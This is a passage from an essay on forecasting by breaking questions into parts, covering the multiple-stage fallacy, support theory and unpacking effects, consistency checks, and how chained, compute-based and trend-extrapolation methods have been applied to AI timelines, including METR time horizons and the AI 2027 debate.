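Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replies that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, and had said so in a footnote. For example, he put a low probability on a simulated mind being too expensive to run, because a society that could simulate a mind would probably have very cheap computers. He had left out other routes on purpose. He gave the main one, reviving the body itself, less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are so toxic. He was not looking for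 a low number either, since he had hoped that cryonics would work and would have signed up if the answer had been above a threshold he set in advance.

Kaufman concedes two points. His first version contained so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, a problem he corrected in a later version. He also agrees that it is very hard to imagine a series of surprising successes and update fully on them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post illustrates this difficulty with Kaufman's own figures, which implied only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that happened, one likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make nine of the ten later problems less likely. To account fully for this, Kaufman would have had to reconsider almost every number on the list.

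This seems to be the strongest argument against long chains. Kaufman knew the rule and applied it carefully, but may still have updated too little. Nobody knows whether Kaufman's answer was too low, because no one has yet been revived or proven impossible to revive.

Kaufman also offers a case where the method works. Companies estimate how many website visitors will become customers by multiplying the share who continue at each step, and he says this does much better than guessing the overall rate. He gives no figures, but the claim is plausible. A company can measure the conditional probabilities by counting how many people who completed one step went on to the next, whereas a forecaster considering Trump or cryonics has to guess them.

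Another commenter recalls that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project multiplied the probabilities of stages "all the time" without apparent harm. If they did, they rarely showed it in their written explanations.

### When listing more routes inflates the total

A forecaster who adds up routes can make the opposite mistake. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of "support", s, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as against B is:

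P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)]

Replacing a general description of an event with a list of specific cases, which psychologists call unpacking, usually makes the evidence for the event seem stronger. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" therefore seems more probable than "death from an accident".

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested this on 52 doctors in Tel Aviv. Each read about a 67-year-old man admitted to hospital with a heart attack and estimated the probability of one outcome, chosen at random from four. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these had to happen, so the estimates should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164%.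 All four were also higher than the rates in the medical literature, so they were inaccurate as well as inconsistent.

The inflation disappeared when there were only two possible outcomes. Medical students in Toronto put the same patient's chance of surviving the hospital stay at 78% and the chance of dying at 21%, which add up to 99%. The inflation seems to come from leaving the alternatives unspecified, since a doctor who considers one of four possible outcomes doesn't give the other three their full weight.

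So on a question like the one about Arafat's remains, a forecaster who estimates each poisoning route separately will probably get too high a total. The risk grows with the number of routes, just as the risk of too low an answer grows with the number of stages. But a longer list can also correct an omission. In another experiment by Redelmeier and colleagues, 59 doctors at Stanford read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Those who saw two named diagnoses gave "none of the above" a probability of 50%. Those who saw three more diagnoses gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%. The longer list probably reminded some doctors of illnesses they had overlooked, but we can't tell from the study which figure was nearer the truth.

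Unpacking an event into specific cases doesn't always raise its judged probability. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* that listing typical cases had no effect and listing unusual ones lowered the estimate. A forecaster who lists only far-fetched routes may therefore arrive at a total that is too low.

### Checks on a decomposition

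The most important check on a chain is to estimate the probability of each stage assuming the earlier ones succeeded. Before giving a number for the fifth stage, the forecaster can write down what would probably have caused the first four to succeed and what else that cause would change. The arithmetic requires conditional probabilities, but no experiment seems to have tested whether this exercise makes people adjust their estimates enough.

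The forecaster should also look for other ways the outcome could happen, and for ways it could fail to happen. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend listing the alternatives in as much detail as the favoured possibility, and suggest that this may reduce overconfidence. They found that such lists change people's estimates, but did not test whether the estimates become more accurate.

Breaking down a question in two different ways helps when the two versions have different errors. If each answer is typically off by a factor of 4.7 and the errors are unrelated, their geometric mean is typically off by a factor of about 3. The gain is smaller if both versions rely on the same doubtful figure. A large gap between the two answers shows that at least one contains a serious mistake.

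Finally, the forecaster can compare the result with a direct estimate and a base rate. Giving each of the 17 candidates an equal chance yielded 6%, and the record of similar candidates yielded 10% to 12%. Both figures should have made Silver doubt his 2%. Of all these checks, base rates have the best support, because using them correlated with accuracy in the Good Judgment Project.

All these comparisons are ways to find inconsistent numbers. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether making forecasts consistent with one another also makes them more accurate. For each of 1,587 questions, an AI model wrote related ones, including the opposite question, questions about a set of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, and questions about stricter or looser versions of the same event. GPT-5.1 forecast each question separately. Yuan and colleagues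 then trained a small language model to revise the forecasts in each group after reading all of them and the reasoning behind them. The Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and the measures of inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%.

Consistency doesn't seem to have caused much of that gain. When the researchers stopped rewarding the small model for consistency, accuracy improved by 9.7%, which is statistically indistinguishable from 9.3%. When they hid the reasoning, the improvement shrank to 2.7%. Moving each group of forecasts to the nearest consistent set of numbers improved accuracy by 2.8%, but asking GPT-5.1 to make them consistent made them 4% less accurate. Averaging ten separate forecasts of each question, without regard to consistency, improved the score by 6.6%.

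An example from the paper helps explain why consistency does so little. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The second can't be more likely than the first, and the nearest consistent answer is 45% for both. Whatever the election result, this adjustment reduces the total squared error over the two questions, because the real outcome has to be consistent. But it can make either forecast worse. If 40% was right for the one-point win, the adjustment made that forecast worse while improving the other. The forecaster can find out which forecast was wrong only by going back to the reasons for each.

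## What happens when the method is applied to AI timelines?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing nearly all human work. Forecasters usually split this question because they have little else to go on. No earlier invention is similar enough to supply a base rate, and a forecaster who predicts 2043 may have to wait until then to be scored. Some parts are easier to check. For example, researchers can track the price of computing every year and test new models soon after release. But forecasters have split the question in very different ways, and their answers range from "probably in 2027" to "almost certainly not by 2043".

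### Ten steps by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used a chain of conditional probabilities. They wrote for an essay contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, whose judges put the chance at between about 10% and 45%. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. The contest defined it as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took to mean under $25 an hour. They listed ten conditions and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones hold:

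| Condition, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
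| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The first five conditions alone give 1.1%, and the other five reduce that by a factor of 2.7.

This looks like a clear case of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a long list of stages makes an event seem too unlikely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected this objection, and they concede that any product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten equally likely steps would each need a probability of about 79% for the product to reach 10%. They argue that they avoided the two usual mistakes by wording the steps generally enough to cover different routes to AGI and by making the probabilities conditional. For example, they assumed that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories much faster than we do today, and would also face a higher risk of war and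 regulation.

One critic replied that conditional probabilities don't solve the problem, because the first five conditions are not separate hurdles. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and a cleverer AI can make do with a clumsier robot. Requiring every factor to reach its own threshold can therefore give too low an estimate. For example, the chance that five independent quantities add up to more than their average total is 50%, but the chance that each is above its own average is only 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that their third step does allow for very efficient software. The critic accepted this but could no longer tell what the first two steps were supposed to measure. The critic seems to be right. When strength in one factor can make up for weakness in another, a forecaster should estimate the quantities and combine them before comparing the result with the requirement.

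The last five conditions, the derailments, come too late in the chain. Once the first five have happened, transformative AGI already exists, and a war can no longer prevent it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explained that they meant earlier wars that delay AGI past 2043. In that case the chain should start with the chance of avoiding such a war, and the probabilities of the technical steps should be conditional on there being none. This matters less than the trade-offs, since removing all five derailments would raise the answer only to 1.1%.

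By December 2026 none of the ten conditions had clearly been settled, but the evidence on some had changed a great deal. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would probably arrive in 2027. If that is even roughly right, the 60% estimate for the algorithms was much too low. The doubts about learning have held up better. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that training by trial and error has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

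The November forecast concerns research and office work, so it leaves out robots, and it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. It therefore doesn't test the rest of the chain.

### Computing power needed and computing power affordable

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a draft report that avoided the problem of trade-offs by comparing the computing power needed to train a transformative AI with the amount a developer could afford in each year. The forecast date is when the affordable amount exceeds the amount needed.

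Cotra estimated the requirement from biology, which is why people call the method "biological anchors". The lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations, and the highest was all the computation done by nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. Between these came estimates based on the size of the brain and of the genome. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them into one probability distribution. On the other side of the comparison, three factors multiply:

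effective computing = spending × computing per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

If the three grow by yearly factors of g₁, g₂ and g₃, the wait is:

years = log(amount needed ÷ amount affordable now) ÷ log(g₁ × g₂ × g₃)

The median was around 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040, partly because AI that could automate AI research now seemed enough to count as transformative, and partly because kinds of training that use less computing seemed more likely to work. Both changes reduced the estimated amount of computing needed.

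The largest error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing, and so more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. But Cotra estimated that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the true rate was about 200%. The 30% figure came mainly from a single paper on how much computing it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012.

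A made-up case shows how much the rate of algorithmic progress matters. Suppose AI needs a billion times more effective computing than developers can afford today, and spending and hardware together grow 2.5-fold a year. The wait is about 18 years if algorithms improve by 30% a year, and about 10 years if they improve by 200%. After a decade, the two rates give estimates of algorithmic efficiency that differ by a factor of more than 4,000. A forecaster who had broken the report's forecast into its parts in 2020 could have seen that this input deserved more than one source.

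Critics mostly objected to the model's reliance on biology. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that engineers would build intelligence differently from evolution, so the amount of computation the brain uses is a poor guide to how much they would need. Another objection was that users had too much freedom to choose the inputs. One forecaster changed each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to a value they found more plausible and got a median of around 2030. A critic asked whether people were choosing inputs to fit their intuitions, since the same model could give 2030 or 2050. The forecaster answered that working through the model had changed their intuition, though an outsider can't check that. Still, the spreadsheet let the two sides see which inputs they disagreed about. Astral Codex Ten judges that Cotra's assumptions have mostly held up better than the challenges to them, but that a date in the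 2050s no longer seems plausible.

### Extending the trend in task length

METR's measurements allow a much shorter calculation. METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It then has a model attempt more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve to the results. The model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean AI can do every eight-hour piece of work. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, which isn't true of most jobs.

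If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then:

time = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ current length)

For example, going from 16 hours to 2,000 hours (about a working year) takes seven doublings. That would take 28 months at four months per doubling, or 49 months at seven.

An error in the doubling time changes the answer proportionally, while errors in the two lengths matter less because of the logarithm. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic mistake in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. At four months per doubling, that moves the date by only about five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. The bigger uncertainty is which period to use. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210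 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In the example, using 210 days instead of 135 moves the date by 17 months.

The trend has become harder to measure as models have improved. METR warned in May 2026 that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. In an earlier update, METR (2026) had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. Doublings also vary in difficulty. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress on short tasks may therefore be a poor guide to progress on long ones.

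So far, though, people who used the trend have tended to forecast too little progress. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra already thought the forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

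### The argument over AI 2027

The best-known forecast to use METR's trend is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its writers thought that year the most likely, though their median estimates were somewhat later. One of the models behind the scenario extended the trend in task length but allowed each doubling to take less time than the last.

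In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of that model. A central objection was to the shrinking doubling times, and a little algebra shows why. If the first doubling takes T months and each one after it takes 10% less, then even infinitely many doublings take only:

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever it is today. It reaches 2,000 hours in 21 months if it starts at 16 hours, and in 33 months if it starts at one minute. If every doubling took four months, it would take 28 and 67 months. So the assumed curve largely determines the date, and the measurements hardly affect it. titotal also argued that the past data gave little support for this curve.

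Eli Lifland, who had worked on the model, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected errors, but defended the general shape of the curve. An AI that can do every task a person can do, however long, has an infinite horizon, so the curve must steepen at some point if such an AI ever arrives. This is a fair argument for some steepening, but it doesn't establish how much or when. By August 2026 the forecasters had largely accepted this limitation of the method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists two "huge weaknesses" of task length: nobody knows what length would amount to full automation of coding, and disagreement over the steepness of the curve leads to vastly different dates.

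Lifland had not fully trusted the original model either. Its forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder was December 2028, but his own median was 2030 because he allowed for mistakes he couldn't identify. In August he thought the later date looked more accurate. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had found that measurable progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

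### Three methods agree, then a surprise

The August update therefore added two other measures. One was the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters preferred, was "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches the level at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Daniel Kokotajlo's best guesses were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. If today's uplift were only 1.04, roughly the lowest value Kokotajlo considered possible, it would take 44 months.

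Estimates based on task length, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. The AI Futures Project, which publishes these forecasts, admitted that its members might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

Less than three months later, the forecasts changed sharply. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that AI progress at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was about twice as fast as before, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group's, their model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. Agreement between the three methods had not prevented this miss, presumably because the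 same people chose the inputs for all three.

Their latest forecast, from 10 November, again compares several methods. Extending the recent trend in "research taste" (skill at choosing what to investigate) gives July or September 2027 for an AI that could replace all human researchers. Employees' reports of uplift point to mid-2028, and the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated points to late 2027. When the group reran its full model and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. Every member now thinks this milestone is likely to be reached in 2027, and they put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

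METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. Outsiders will find it hard to assess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also said it would not be surprised by a true speed-up from 1.3 to 3. An error in that estimate would affect several of the November methods, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) tests the estimate by breaking it down. Capability depends on both training computing and better algorithms. If only the algorithms have sped up, they must be improving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing is fixed, research speeds up with the square root of labour, so AI must be multiplying labour by four to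 nine. Cotra raises this to about 10 because the easier discoveries have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12. The match is encouraging, although the square root is a convenient assumption and staff may overrate their tools.

Ramez Naam draws nearly the opposite conclusion from data on work inside OpenAI and Google. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he calculates that extrapolations of METR's trend overstate the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. Under the formula, a constant gap of that size would mean a delay of about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster rate. If the gap is growing, as Naam says, the doubling time for real work is also longer, and the delay could be much greater.

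### Using the parts to decide what to watch

Forecasters can also split the question without calculating a date, to see how news should change their minds. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop in which AI improves AI into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. After METR's report, Davidson, a researcher who models this loop, became much more confident in the first link but only slightly more in the other two, since a shortage of computing for experiments could still weaken the second. Davidson therefore expected AI research to be automated much sooner, but raised the estimated chance of a runaway acceleration afterwards only moderately.

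The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, had already tried a more systematic version. In interviews in 2022 and 2023, its researchers asked 21 AI experts and three superforecasters what they might learn in the coming years that would most change their view of the danger from AI. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, arranged in "conditional trees" that lead from near-term events to the final question of whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The study was about catastrophe rather than AI timelines, but the method would suit either.

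To score a question, the researchers needed its chance of a "yes" and the probability of catastrophe after each answer. A question is informative if its answer is likely to change the final forecast a lot. For example, using invented numbers and a simplified score, a forecaster might put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. One question has a 50% chance of a yes, which would raise the forecast to 9%, while a no would lower it to 1%. The expected change is 4 percentage points. Another question has a 2% chance of a yes, which would raise the forecast to 50%, while a no would lower it to 4.1%. A yes to the second question would change the forecast far more, but it is so unlikely that the expected change is only 1.8 points.

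On average, the experts' questions that resolved by 2030 were about nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. But the probabilities came from only eight superforecasters, and informativeness here means how far they expected to change their minds. This measure also gives little weight to surprises. In August 2026, a question about whether AI would be speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold by November might well have ranked low, because even Kokotajlo's model made a "yes" very unlikely. METR's report then brought his date forward by at least a year.
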